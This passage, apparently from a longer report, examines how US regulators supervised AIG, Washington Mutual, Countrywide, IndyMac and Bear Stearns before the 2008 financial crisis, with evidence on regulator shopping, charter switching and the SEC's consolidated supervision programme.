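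### The New York Fed takes a look

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no supervisory authority over AIG. It took an interest in AIG in the summer of 2008 because it was considering whether to offer emergency loans to more kinds of large firm. On 29 July Robert Willumstad, AIG's chief executive, asked Timothy Geithner, who then ran the New York Fed, about borrowing from the Fed. As Willumstad recalled it, Geithner replied that a loan would only make a run by AIG's creditors more likely.

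In August the New York Fed set up a team to study AIG and GE Capital, both very large borrowers in the commercial paper market, and New York Fed officials met the OTS. The FCIC reports that the OTS was "generally comfortable" with AIG's liquidity and confident that the company could raise money if it had to. AIG borrowed $3.25 billion that month, but had to pay 8.25 percent interest.

The New York Fed disagreed with the OTS. In August 2008 Kevin Coffey, one of its analysts, wrote a memo listing concerns that included AIG's losses from securities lending, the collateral calls on its swaps, the further calls that a downgrade would trigger and its small reserve of standby credit. Early in September a colleague, Danielle Vicente, described AIG's liquidity as "precarious". Within weeks, a team with no authority over AIG had connected the securities lending losses with the collateral calls. This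 was easier than it would have been a year earlier, since AIG had by then reported large losses. Goldman Sachs sent its clients a similar warning four days after Coffey's memo. But the OTS had the same evidence and had supervised AIG for eight years.

The New York Fed could not order AIG to sell assets or raise capital. It could advise, and the Fed could lend, as it did on 16 September.

### A narrow mandate, poorly carried out

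Finn defended the OTS by saying that Congress had given it the job of protecting a thrift. He said nobody had authority over the danger a large firm might pose to the whole economy, and that the OTS "has never had that authority or those aspirations". He is right about the law. No agency had a duty to ask what AIG's failure would do to its trading partners, and the OTS could have met every requirement of the statute without asking.

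The part about aspirations is harder to accept, because the OTS had sought the European role. Reich told the FCIC that the agency had hoped to grow into its responsibility for AIG but was "like a gnat on an elephant". More importantly, the OTS did not need a mandate over systemic risk to find AIG's main weakness, which was the danger of running out of cash. That danger threatened AIG itself before it threatened anyone else, and the OTS already rated the whole group's capital, risk management, earnings and liquidity. An ordinary liquidity examination should have covered how much cash AIG would need if the insured securities fell in price or the rating agencies downgraded the company.

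Polakoff accepted much more of the blame. He told the U.S. House of Representatives under oath that the OTS should have stopped the swap business in 2004 and had the power, staff and expertise to do so. He said the OTS regulated the company selling credit default swaps, even if the swaps themselves were unregulated. In his view, the agency's mistake was failing to foresee how bad the housing market would become.

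This admission probably overstates both the OTS's legal power and how well it performed. The OTS could restrict an activity if it seriously threatened the thrift, but AIG Financial Products did no business with AIG's thrift. Polakoff told the committee that a thrift stays open if its holding company goes bankrupt, and agreed that AIG's would be relatively healthy on its own. AIG could have used these facts to challenge an order to stop selling swaps. The OTS might still have got its way through informal pressure, since few companies want a public fight with their supervisor.

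Polakoff made the examiners' task sound harder than it was. An examiner in 2004 could have read the swap contracts, found the collateral terms and asked AIG where the cash would come from. None of that required predicting house prices in 2008, which nobody could reasonably have expected. Polakoff conceded that the OTS had failed to identify the liquidity risk. His confidence in the agency's staff is hard to reconcile with its decision to postpone the detailed review for lack of time and people. Peirce adds that responsibility for AIG kept moving between parts of the OTS. The last move, from Washington to Finn's northeast region, came in July 2008.

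The OTS's narrow mandate explains why it put the savings bank first and why it might have struggled to ban the swaps, but not its shallow 2007 review, its failure to follow up on the Texas warning or its comfort with AIG's liquidity in August 2008. The law prevented state regulators from seeing the swaps, but New York's acceptance of the mortgage securities in 2006 was a judgement within its powers that turned out badly.

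Peirce argues instead that AIG needed better risk management, not another regulator. She counts more than 400 regulators worldwide with authority over some part of the company. She thinks market participants would have learned that lesson more effectively if the government had let AIG fail. Her best evidence is securities lending, which did great damage inside insurers that the states regulated closely. The Congressional Oversight Panel blamed the OTS far more than she does, but it also thought a better regulatory structure was unlikely to have prevented a build-up of risk that AIG's own managers did not understand.

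The figure of 400 regulators is less significant than it seems, because nearly all of them were responsible for only one subsidiary or one country. Only the OTS could examine both the swap unit and the parent that guaranteed it. Better risk management and better supervision are not really alternatives, because the OTS had been criticising AIG's risk management since at least March 2006 but did not insist on enough change. The sophisticated banks that bought AIG's swaps did not provide much market discipline either. They had accepted its guarantee on generous terms for years, and nobody had checked whether AIG could pay. Letting AIG fail might have made such banks more careful next time, but it would have been expensive.

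The rescue also left AIG with less formal supervision. The OTS lost its authority over the parent company as soon as the government took its stake, because AIG was no longer legally a thrift holding company. SIGTARP's *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by the inspector general for the bailout programme, found that AIG's non-insurance financial business had then gone more than two years without a consolidated banking regulator.

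## How lenders chose their supervisor, and what it changed

AIG came under the OTS because it opened a small savings bank. Lenders could choose their supervisor more directly, by changing charter. A bank did not need its current supervisor's permission to leave, though the new agency was supposed to turn away any bank it considered unsound. This allowed regulator shopping, in which a firm chooses its charter, legal form or location to get the supervisor it prefers. In 1974 Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Fed, warned that regulators "are sometimes played off against one another" (quoted in Rezende 2014, *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*). But until after the crisis, economists had little more than anecdotes about whether switching weakened supervision.

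### Fees that left with the firm

Fees from national banks funded almost all of the OCC's budget, and the OTS charged its thrifts in the same way. Most state banking departments also charged fees, but the Fed and the FDIC examined state banks for free, so a state charter was usually cheaper. Because fees depended mainly on a firm's assets, an agency lost much more money when a large firm left than when a small one did.

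The largest firm under the OTS was Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle thrift with about $300 billion of assets. It supplied up to 15 percent of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to the Treasury's inspector general (Thorson 2010, *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*). In 2007 the OTS spent about 31,000 hours examining WaMu, roughly the work of 15 full-time employees. The agency had around 1,000 employees, so if its costs were roughly proportional to its staff, WaMu's fees paid for more than 100 of them. If WaMu had left, the OTS would have lost far more in fees than it saved on examinations.

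The OTS had reason to worry about losing institutions. Granja and Leuz (2017) report in *The Death of a Regulator* that the number of thrifts it supervised fell from 1,628 in 1994 to 815 in 2007. Between 1998 and 2010, 120 thrifts became commercial banks and only 43 commercial banks became thrifts. In its 2007 strategic plan, the OTS wrote that it "listens to, learns from, and collaborates with" the institutions it regulated. The Center for Responsible Lending, a campaign group, criticized this attitude in *Neglect and Inaction*, accusing both the OTS and the OCC of treating banks as customers who might take their fees elsewhere.

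### Countrywide changes charter

In November 2006 the mortgage lender Countrywide announced that it would give up its national bank charter and become a thrift. The change took effect in March 2007 and moved a bank with $88.9 billion of assets from the OCC to the OTS, which also replaced the Fed as supervisor of the parent company. The OTS needed the business, because Citigroup and Capital One had decided that year to move large operations from thrift charters to national bank charters.

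Countrywide said it would be better off with one main regulator than two, and that the Office of Thrift Supervision's (OTS) focus on housing suited its business. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) summarised these reasons as saving time and money, and reported two other explanations for the switch from outsiders.

One explanation for Countrywide's decision to move to the OTS was that it would be easier on risky mortgages. Six weeks earlier, the federal agencies had issued joint guidance on "nontraditional" loans such as the option ARM, an adjustable-rate mortgage that lets the borrower pay less than the interest due. For example, a family that owes $400,000 at 7 percent is charged about $2,333 a month in interest but might choose a minimum payment of $1,300. The lender adds the other $1,033 to the debt, and after some years the required payment jumps.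 A thrift executive told a newspaper that the OTS was "a little more relaxed" about such products. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later gave a similar account, saying that Countrywide left because the OCC was looking harder at its property appraisals and the Fed disliked option ARMs.

The other explanation was that the OTS had a firmer legal basis than the OCC for exempting its lenders from state lending laws. The OCC was about to defend its power to grant such exemptions before the Supreme Court.

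Countrywide and its critics can both be right about why it switched supervisors, since an agency that knows mortgages well may also be more comfortable with risky ones. But the timing limits how much harm the switch can have done. Countrywide had held a national bank charter since 2001, so it made most of its bad loans under the OCC and the Fed. Subprime mortgages were already failing when it moved to the OTS in March 2007. The OTS may still have let Countrywide hide its problems for longer.

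### Five years of findings at Washington Mutual

WaMu had been under the OTS for years, so any effect of competition between regulators would have come from the possibility of its leaving. In 2005 it moved from traditional fixed-rate mortgages towards subprime loans and option ARMs. WaMu estimated that an option ARM was more than eight times as profitable as a government-backed loan. It let borrowers state their income without supporting documents on 73 percent of its option ARMs. Outside brokers arranged most of its mortgages, and in 2007 it had 14 employees to oversee more than 34,000 brokers.

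From at least 2003, the examiners criticised WaMu's underwriting, which is the process of deciding whether a borrower can repay. They recorded 545 findings between 2003 and 2007, many of them repeats, but relied largely on WaMu's own computer system to track whether it had fixed the problems.

Supervisors give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Banks rated 1 or 2 are fundamentally sound, while a 3 brings more frequent examinations and often higher fees. The OTS gave WaMu a 2 every year from 2001 to 2007. When Thorson's staff asked why, examiners replied that WaMu was making money and its loans were performing. Under the agency's own guidance, recent profits were not enough if a thrift was taking a lot of credit risk. Early performance is also an especially poor test of an option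 ARM, because a borrower who can choose a very low payment has little reason to default until the payment jumps.

The OTS never took formal enforcement action over WaMu's safety and soundness. After WaMu had lost $1 billion in a quarter, the OTS took its first informal action in March 2008, a board resolution that WaMu itself had drafted. Two OTS officials objected that the resolution did not require specific corrections, but the agency's West Region director approved it anyway. The second informal action was a memorandum of understanding. The FDIC wanted it to require $5 billion of new capital, but the OTS thought that WaMu had enough capital and that the FDIC's model was flawed. The OTS signed a weaker version on 7 September, 18 days before it closed WaMu.

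The FDIC had good reason to be involved. WaMu held about $188 billion of deposits and the insurance fund contained about $45 billion. Every year from 2005 to 2008 the FDIC asked to use its backup examination powers, and the OTS resisted in some way each time:

- In 2005 it did not let the FDIC review Long Beach Mortgage, WaMu's subprime affiliate.
- In 2006 it refused the request altogether, until the two headquarters became involved.
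- In 2007 it kept the FDIC's examiners away from the loan files.
- In 2008 it complained that nine FDIC examiners were too many.

The FDIC could also have taken its own enforcement action, but a senior official there said this would have looked like an "act of war", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The subcommittee also found that the OTS gave its thrifts more than a year to comply with the mortgage guidance, while other agencies required prompt compliance. WaMu had calculated that the new standards would cut its lending by a third.

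In *Statement of John M. Reich* (2010), the former OTS director defended the agency before the same subcommittee. He put WaMu's share of OTS revenue at 12 or 13 percent and said he had never felt any need to preserve the firm for its fees. He called the suggestion an insult to career examiners. He argued that WaMu failed because depositors withdrew $16.4 billion in ten days after Lehman's bankruptcy, while the bank still met its capital requirements. The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase at no cost to the insurance fund. Reich also justified limiting the FDIC's access on the grounds that a second agency on site could confuse managers about who was in charge, duplicate requests for information and alarm the public.

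A run was the immediate cause of WaMu's failure, as Reich says, but the bank's $4.2 billion loss in the first half of 2008 gave depositors a reason to run. Thorson thought that loan losses would eventually have used up its capital anyway. The defence of the limits on the FDIC is weaker. By Reich's account, the FDIC needed the OTS's consent to examine a thrift rated 1 or 2 but could freely examine one rated 3 or worse. The OTS's generous rating therefore also let it keep out the agency most likely to question that rating. While at the FDIC, Reich had himself persuaded the OTS to reverse a similar refusal at Superior Bank, but too late to save the bank.

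The evidence that fees influenced WaMu's supervision is circumstantial. Thorson and the subcommittee both reported how much WaMu paid, but neither cited a decision that an official made because of it. Reich said that his greatest regret was not stopping loans with undocumented incomes, and that West Coast lenders' 20 years of low losses on them had influenced him. His account describes misplaced confidence in those loans. Depending on a firm's fees may make such confidence easier for an agency to keep, but the WaMu case alone is not enough to show that it did.

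### IndyMac's capital arrives early

IndyMac, another thrift known for risky loans, failed on 11 July 2008 at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion. Its holding company had put new capital into it in May, and the OTS let IndyMac record the money in its accounts for the quarter that ended on 31 March. This made it appear "well capitalised" at that date.

Without that status, IndyMac would have needed a waiver from the FDIC to accept brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers and place with banks. Backdating the capital made the waiver unnecessary. The regional director who approved the backdating had also accepted WaMu's board resolution. After Thorson's office reported the matter, the OTS put the director on leave, and he later retired. According to Granja and Leuz, the inspector general also found backdating at a third thrift, BankUnited, and concluded that the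 OTS had both permitted and directed the practice.

This is stronger evidence of leniency than the ratings at WaMu, because the date money arrives is not a matter of judgement. But it is weak evidence that competition between supervisors caused the leniency. A thrift so close to failure had little chance of finding another supervisor to take it, so the OTS had no need to be lenient to keep it.

### Federal charters and state lending laws

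A lender's charter also determined which lending laws applied to it. North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and many states followed. These laws typically covered loans with high interest rates or fees. They restricted terms such as prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early, and balloon payments, which leave a large sum due at the end. Some required lenders to check that the borrower could repay. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier research in which a prepayment penalty made foreclosure on a refinanced loan 20 percent more likely, and a balloon payment made it about 50 percent more likely. Prepayment penalties were a particular problem for subprime borrowers, whose loans were designed to be refinanced after two or three years.

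The OTS had exempted federal thrifts and their subsidiaries from state credit laws in 1996, a step lawyers call preemption. In August 2003 the OCC ruled that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or to its subprime subsidiary, First Franklin. In February 2004 it extended the exemption to all national banks and their subsidiaries, and to most state laws on mortgage credit. The OCC argued that only federal law should govern national banks' mortgage lending. A single set of rules is convenient for a bank that lends in 50 states, but the federal rules were much looser than the strictest state rules.

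Preemption also meant that much of the lending in a state could fall outside its law after the state tightened it. In states with these laws, exempt lenders made 16 percent of high-cost loans in 2004 and 46 percent in 2007. Some of that increase may reflect the failure of independent mortgage companies in 2007.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the OCC's rule made lending riskier, using a large sample of subprime and similar mortgages that lenders had sold into private securitisations. To separate the rule's effect from the general fall in lending standards, they compared how lending changed after 2004 at national banks in states with strong laws, where the rule removed a real restriction, with how it changed in states without such laws and at lenders under other regulators. After the rule, the national banks made more loans with risky features in the strong-law states, and their loans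 there became more likely to default. For refinancing, default risk often rose more at these banks than at independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law.

A Columbia Law School programme for state attorneys general funded the study, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010), and those officials had an interest in the result. The sample also leaves out loans that banks kept on their own books. But a separate study points the same way. *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) found that after the rule, national banks made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties in states with laws against predatory lending than in states without them.

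Di Maggio and colleagues also found an effect on lenders that the OCC did not supervise. In counties where national banks had a large market share, these competitors began offering more loans with risky features that state law had not restricted, such as deferred repayment and low introductory rates. The OCC's exemption therefore appears to have weakened lending standards even among firms that had never changed supervisor.

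Neither study can show how much of the national crisis came from preemption. In 2004, lenders still subject to state law made 84 percent of the high-cost loans in the states concerned, so the exemption cannot explain most of the risky lending that year.

### What happened to ratings after a switch

Colonial Bank changed supervisors three times. It joined the Federal Reserve System in 1997, took a national charter in 2003 and went back to a state charter in 2008, when the OCC was preparing to downgrade it. The bank failed in 2009. Rezende asked whether banks generally got better ratings by switching supervisors.

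The study covers examinations from 1993 to 2012 of commercial banks with between $20 million and $500 million of assets. In the raw figures, about a third of national banks rated 3 that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter improved, compared with about half of those that switched.

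These figures could mislead because agencies should accept only sound banks, so the banks that switched may have been sounder than those that didn't. Rezende therefore used fees, which can give a bank a reason to switch that is unrelated to its condition. New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank reaches $50 million in assets, which may push it towards a national charter without changing the quality of its loans. Rezende calculated what each bank would have paid the OCC and its state if fees depended only on size, and used the results to predict which banks would switch.

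By this method, moving from a national to a state charter cut a bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12 percent to almost zero, and moving from a state to a national charter cut it from 14 percent to almost zero. The size of these effects is doubtful. A simpler model, without the fees, gave reductions of 7 and 9 percentage points, and Rezende attributes most of the difference to the mathematical form of the model. The fee data are also imperfect, because Rezende had to apply the states' 2013 fee schedules to every earlier year. Still, in all the estimates, switching lowered the chance of a rating of 3 or worse. On the full scale from 1 to 5, however, Rezende found some evidence that moving from a state to a national charter made ratings worse, partly because banks rated 1 were less likely to keep that rating if they switched.

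Banks that had switched supervisors failed more often than others with the same rating, as we would expect if supervisors rated newcomers too generously. Among banks rated 2 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years failed about 50 percent more often between 2007 and 2012. Among banks rated 1, they failed about three times as often. In a model that also accounted for the banks' finances, a bank that had switched in the past four years had a 0.74 percent chance of failing in a given year, against 0.27 percent for one that had not. Switching did not necessarily cause the failures, since riskier banks may be keener to switch.

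Switching supervisors in either direction cut the chance of a rating of 3 or worse. If state supervisors were just softer than the OCC, that chance should have risen for banks moving to the OCC. The result fits the idea that each agency treated newcomers better than the banks it already had, at least when a bad rating was possible.

Agencies need not have done this deliberately. A bank can gain from switching because its new supervisor wants its fees, but also because that supervisor doesn't know the bank yet. When Vineyard Bank moved to the OCC in 2006, the OCC rated it 2 without knowing about some steps its previous supervisors had taken to address problems there, according to an OCC official. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in 2007 and kept its rating of 2 until its first full examination there, when the OCC lowered it to 5. By then 17 months had passed since the last full examination,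 although the limit was 12.

### The same bank under two sets of examiners

From the mid-1990s, under US law, state and federal examiners took turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and the bank could not choose whose turn it was. This allowed a fairer comparison of the agencies, because both examined the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) used the rotation to compare state and federal ratings of the same bank between 1996 and early 2011.

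Researchers found that federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank's rating. The table shows which examiners made the rating changes.

| Banks examined in turn by | Downgrades by the federal agency | Upgrades by the federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| A state and the Fed | 76 percent | 43 percent |
| A state and the FDIC | 65 percent | 58 percent |

The Fed was stricter in both respects, while the FDIC made more changes of both kinds. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners, and some began to adjust before those examiners arrived. These effects were modest, at 3 to 8 percent of a bank's normal variation for each extra quarter under a federal agency.

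The design is better at showing whether the agencies differed than why. The gap was wider for the largest quarter of banks in each state, which paid the most in fees and could most easily afford to leave. This is consistent with fees making state supervisors reluctant to be strict, but Agarwal and colleagues describe their evidence on causes as far from conclusive. The gap was also wider in states with more experienced examiners, which has no obvious connection with fees.

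The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state agencies, objected in a letter to the researchers (CSBS 2012). It argued that state and federal examiners worked together so closely that it was hard to attribute a rating to one or the other. It also complained that the researchers had assumed harsher ratings were more accurate, and had offered no evidence that banks had captured their state supervisors. It pointed out that the FDIC, which also upgraded more often, accounted for 86 percent of the cases.

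The point about cooperation is less damaging than it sounds, because if both agencies had a say in every rating, the ratings should have been more alike, and cooperation would tend to hide a difference between the agencies. The objection about accuracy is stronger. A strict examiner can be wrong, and the main evidence that state leniency did harm is that more banks failed in states where the gap was wider. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, those states may have had weaker banks or worse local economies. CSBS also fairly complained that the paper opened with WaMu, which no state supervised.

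The rotation did not include thrifts. Agarwal and colleagues also compared all the agencies, controlling for lasting differences between banks, and found that the OTS was the only federal agency no stricter than the average state regulator. This comparison is less reliable than the one based on the rotation, because thrifts and banks had chosen their charters.

### What changed when the OTS closed

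Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. On 21 July 2011, its 649 federal thrifts moved to the OCC and its 59 state-chartered thrifts moved to the FDIC. None of them had chosen the move, so Granja and Leuz could compare changes in the thrifts after it with changes in commercial banks that kept the same supervisor.

Recorded bad loans rose at once. The share of loans that the former OTS thrifts reported as nonperforming increased by about 0.4 percentage points relative to other banks, or around 30 percent of the average level. The thrifts also set aside more money for losses and were more likely to face enforcement action. Part of the increase in reported bad loans came from a difference in rules. The OTS had let thrifts wait until foreclosure to write off a bad loan, while the OCC required a write-off as soon as the loan looked uncollectible. The OCC's rule was stricter,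 but this part of the increase doesn't show that OTS examiners had ignored bad loans.

Granja and Leuz found that small-business lending by the former OTS thrifts rose by about 10 percent relative to other banks. They used loan data that larger lenders had to report by county, and compared lenders in the same county and year so that local demand would not distort the result. The increase was concentrated in thrifts with plenty of capital. Thrifts with below-average capital cut their lending, as bankers often warn will happen under strict supervision.

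Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors made thrifts manage themselves better. Lending rose most at thrifts that replaced directors or adopted formal risk models. Some thrifts were also moving away from mortgages, but that did not account for the whole increase. The result comes from a period when most surviving thrifts had recovered from the crisis, so it may not hold for a supervisor that becomes stricter during a crisis.

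### The case for letting banks choose

One argument for choice is specialisation. A lobbyist for community banks told American Banker that the OTS "understands the business better", and a mortgage lender has an honest reason to want a supervisor that does. Supporters also say choice protects banks from overbearing regulators, because a bank can leave if examiners make unreasonable demands. The threat of losing banks may also encourage agencies to drop pointless rules. State supervisors add that they know local conditions better than a federal agency.

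Bank owners may not want the weakest supervisor. In *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, Bisetti (2019) studied small banks after the Fed unexpectedly reduced its off-site supervision, which relies on reports and data. The banks' market value fell by 7 percent relative to their book value, apparently because owners had to spend more on monitoring managers themselves. A bank might choose a demanding supervisor to reassure its shareholders, but managers usually have a large say in the choice and may prefer less scrutiny.

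Specialisation did not help much at WaMu. The OTS's examiners understood the loans well enough to criticise them for five years, but the agency did not follow up with enforcement. The thrifts' small-business lending did not suffer overall when they moved to agencies with less experience of housing finance. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found no fall in new lending when the stricter federal examiners took over. These results make it harder to argue that the strict agencies were overbearing. But they do not show how valuable it is for banks to be able to switch regulators, since the strict agencies may have been reasonable partly because banks could leave.

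### A lax agency or a race between agencies?

An agency can be lax for reasons unrelated to competition, and competition can weaken supervision even if no agency starts out lax. The evidence on the OTS mainly shows that the agency was lax. Its thrifts reported more bad loans as soon as they were moved to stricter supervisors, and they had not chosen to move. The rotation study also measures a difference between agencies, at banks that had no say in who examined them. Rezende's finding that switching in either direction made a bad rating less likely is the best evidence that competition weakened supervision, but it comes from small commercial banks and also has innocent explanations.

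Dependence on fees alone does not seem to make an agency as lenient as the OTS was, because the OCC was also funded by fees and was stricter with the same thrifts. The OCC was larger and banks wanted its charter, whereas the OTS was losing firms and relied on WaMu for an eighth or more of its revenue. This plausibly made the OTS more lenient, and Countrywide's move suggests that some lenders found its reputation attractive. A direct test would compare how the OTS treated thrifts that could easily leave with how it treated those that could not, but none of these studies does so.

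Closing the OTS removed the lax agency, and few of its former thrifts then sought another supervisor. Of the 649 that passed to the OCC, 39 had switched to the Fed or the FDIC by the end of June 2012, and another 49 left the OCC over the following years. To discourage banks in general from shopping for a supervisor, the federal agencies had said in 2009 that a bank should keep its rating when it changed charter, and that they should reject applicants with serious enforcement actions pending. Dodd-Frank added further conditions for switching. Banks could still choose between national and state charters, and the OCC and most states still charged fees to the banks that chose them.

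## How the SEC supervised investment banks by consent

Banks and thrifts had some choice of supervisor, but they had to have one. An investment bank that owned no bank or thrift could operate without a supervisor for its whole group. In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) programme to supervise an investment bank's whole group if the firm agreed. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. By late September 2008 JPMorgan Chase had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a takeover, and the Fed had approved Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as bank holding companies.

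### Lower capital in return for access

The European directive that made AIG look for a recognised group supervisor put the same pressure on Wall Street's investment banks. Without such a supervisor, an investment bank could face extra capital charges in Europe or have to set up a separate holding company there. No American statute required these banks to accept the SEC as group supervisor. The SEC supervised their broker-dealers, and learned about the parent companies and their other subsidiaries mainly from reports the broker-dealers filed.

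The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) let a broker-dealer use its own mathematical models to calculate its capital if its holding company consented to group-wide supervision.

To calculate its net capital under the standard rule, a broker-dealer subtracted a fixed percentage of the value of each security it held, to allow for a fall in price. It had to subtract the whole value of any security that had no ready market. The new method replaced many of these deductions with a value-at-risk model, which estimates the ten-day loss that a firm should exceed only 1 percent of the time. The firm multiplied that estimate by at least three. For $100 million of securities with no ready market, the standard deduction was $100 million. If an approved model estimated a ten-day loss of $4 million, the new deduction could be as little as $12 million. The model could use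 only one year of price history, although the firm also had to consider the effects of market stress.

The SEC expected 11 broker-dealers to apply, six of which belonged to groups that already had a supervisor. It expected their deductions to fall by about 40 percent on average, or $13 billion in total. It valued this reduction at only $26 million a year, because it assumed that firms could move the capital elsewhere in the group and earn an extra 0.2 percent on it. It estimated that the five investment banks would together save $40 million a year by not needing European holding companies. On these figures, avoiding the European requirement was worth more to the firms than the lower deductions. But the $26 million excludes any profit from holding riskier securities once those securities required less capital. The SEC acknowledged that firms might change what they held, but did not estimate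 the effect.

Most of the 20 letters the SEC received supported the idea. One commenter questioned using models if they would lower capital, and some questioned whether the SEC had the legal authority to do this at all.

### Powers on paper and people to use them

Consent gave the SEC much more access than before. Each holding company had to report its capital and main risks every month, maintain risk controls for the whole group, and let the SEC examine the parent and any important affiliate that had no supervisor of its own. It also had to calculate a Basel capital ratio and tell the SEC if the ratio fell below 10 percent or was likely to.

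The SEC added a liquidity test that the Basel rules did not require, under which a firm had to be able to survive for a year without unsecured borrowing. Under agreements with Britain's Financial Services Authority in April 2006, each firm also had to keep $10 billion in cash or easily sold securities, or $5 billion for Bear, the smallest.

If a broker-dealer's capital before deductions for risk fell below $5 billion, or if it broke the programme's rules, the SEC could restrict its business, demand a plan to raise capital or make it use the standard deductions again. The SEC could also impose conditions on the parent. But the firm had accepted all these powers as conditions of an exemption it had asked for, and the SEC's last resort was to revoke that exemption. A firm could leave by giving 45 days' notice, which the SEC could lengthen.

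The programme had very few staff. The SEC Office of Inspector General's 2008 audit, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, counted about 13 people who monitored the firms, in teams of three, and seven who inspected them. The OTS had used the equivalent of 15 full-time employees to examine Washington Mutual alone. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved the inspections from another office to the division that ran the programme, which completed none in the next 18 months. The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms before finishing their initial inspections.

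### Bear Stearns passes the tests and fails

Bear Stearns joined the programme in November 2005. By its own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate, it met the programme's capital standard the whole time, including in its last week. Its liquid reserves rose from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times what the SEC required.

Those reserves did not get Bear through the week of 10 March. Rumours spread that it was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing its loans, even when Bear offered government-agency securities worth more than the loans. On Friday 14 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it money through JPMorgan. By that evening the loan was clearly not going to be enough, and Bear expected to file for bankruptcy on Monday unless somebody bought it. On Sunday JPMorgan announced that it would buy Bear.

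The SEC's liquidity test assumed that a firm might lose its unsecured loans but could still borrow against good collateral. For example, a firm with $20 billion of reserves, $15 billion of unsecured debt due within a year and $100 billion of repo due within days would pass the test, because its reserves cover the unsecured debt. But if repo lenders refused to renew a quarter of their loans, the firm would have to find $25 billion almost at once.

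Bear's managers had partly anticipated this. From November 2006 they worked on a plan that covered cash over 60 days instead of a year and did not assume that secured loans would always be available. As part of the plan, they tried to get lenders to commit in advance. The auditors thought this more realistic than the SEC's test. Bear was also replacing unsecured borrowing with secured borrowing, and so depended more on the kind of funding that the SEC's test assumed would remain available. The auditors took this shift as a sign that lenders thought Bear had too little capital to deserve unsecured loans. The SEC's staff replied that many firms were doing the same because secured funding was cheaper and seemed more reliable.

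### Warnings the SEC did not act on

The SEC's staff knew before Bear joined that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that its borrowing was high and that its mortgage risk managers were understaffed, at times lacked expertise, and worked so close to the traders that their independence was doubtful. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the staff made no effort to limit the mortgages or the borrowing. The finance professor Albert Kyle, who advised the auditors, found no sign that the SEC had pressed Bear to raise new equity before March 2008, and Bear raised none in 2007 or 2008.

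A separate part of the SEC, which reviews companies' public reports, was also slow. It took seven and a half months to ask Bear for more detail about subprime mortgages in its 2006 annual report. Bear's reply was due in October 2007 and arrived at the end of January 2008. The SEC finished reviewing it in April, after Bear had collapsed.

The division that ran the programme called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff and that the auditors had not interviewed Bear's managers about critical points. It thought its job was to check that Bear measured and controlled its risks, and that Bear should choose its own business strategy. It compared the crisis to a fifteen-foot storm surge, and said the SEC had built a ten-foot levee where international standards called for eight feet.

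The staff were right that the audit did not explain why Bear failed, and the auditors said so too. But the levee is a poor comparison for the mortgages, because the staff had watched the mortgage risk grow inside the firm. Under Basel II, which the programme used, supervisors should also look beyond the minimum ratio and demand more capital from a firm whose risks the formula does not capture. Bear's compliance with the 10 percent standard was therefore not a good reason to leave it alone.

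Kyle thought the SEC had behaved as if it had no mandate to make Bear raise capital while its ratio was above 10 percent. The staff disagreed, writing that they had always believed they could make a firm raise capital or shrink, and that they had told firms in the programme to reduce outsized exposures. If they did have that power, they chose not to use it to reduce Bear's mortgage exposure, which calls their judgement into question.

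### Lehman after March

After Bear's collapse, the SEC pushed the other four firms to hold more liquid assets, borrow for longer and plan how to raise capital. It began work on tests in which a firm also lost much of its secured funding. These measures dealt with the weakness that had brought down Bear, but they came late, and lenders are least likely to offer longer loans just after a similar firm has collapsed.

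The SEC also invited examiners from the New York Fed to review the firms' funding. This made sense because the Fed could lend to a firm in trouble and the SEC could not. But the two agencies did not sign a formal agreement to share information until July 2008, ten weeks before Lehman went bankrupt. An employee at one of the firms told the auditors that the SEC seemed to worry only about customers' assets and the Fed only about bank deposits.

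Lehman also owned a thrift, so the OTS was its group supervisor by law, while the SEC supervised the group with Lehman's consent. By the summer of 2008 the Federal Reserve, which could lend to Lehman, was also reviewing its funding by invitation.

### Did the 2004 rule lift a cap on borrowing?

In a popular but mistaken account of the crisis, the 2004 rule removed a limit of 12 to 1 on the investment banks' leverage, and Bear's then rose to 33 to 1. The economist Andrew Lo, quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012), traced the error to Lee Pickard, a former senior SEC official who had helped to draft the original capital rule. Well-known economists and legal scholars then repeated it.

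The old rule contained two tests. One set a limit of 15 to 1, with a warning at 12 to 1, but the large broker-dealers used the other, which dated from 1975 and required net capital of at least 2 percent of what customers owed the firm. If customers owed a broker-dealer $50 billion, it needed $1 billion of net capital, however much the firm itself had borrowed.

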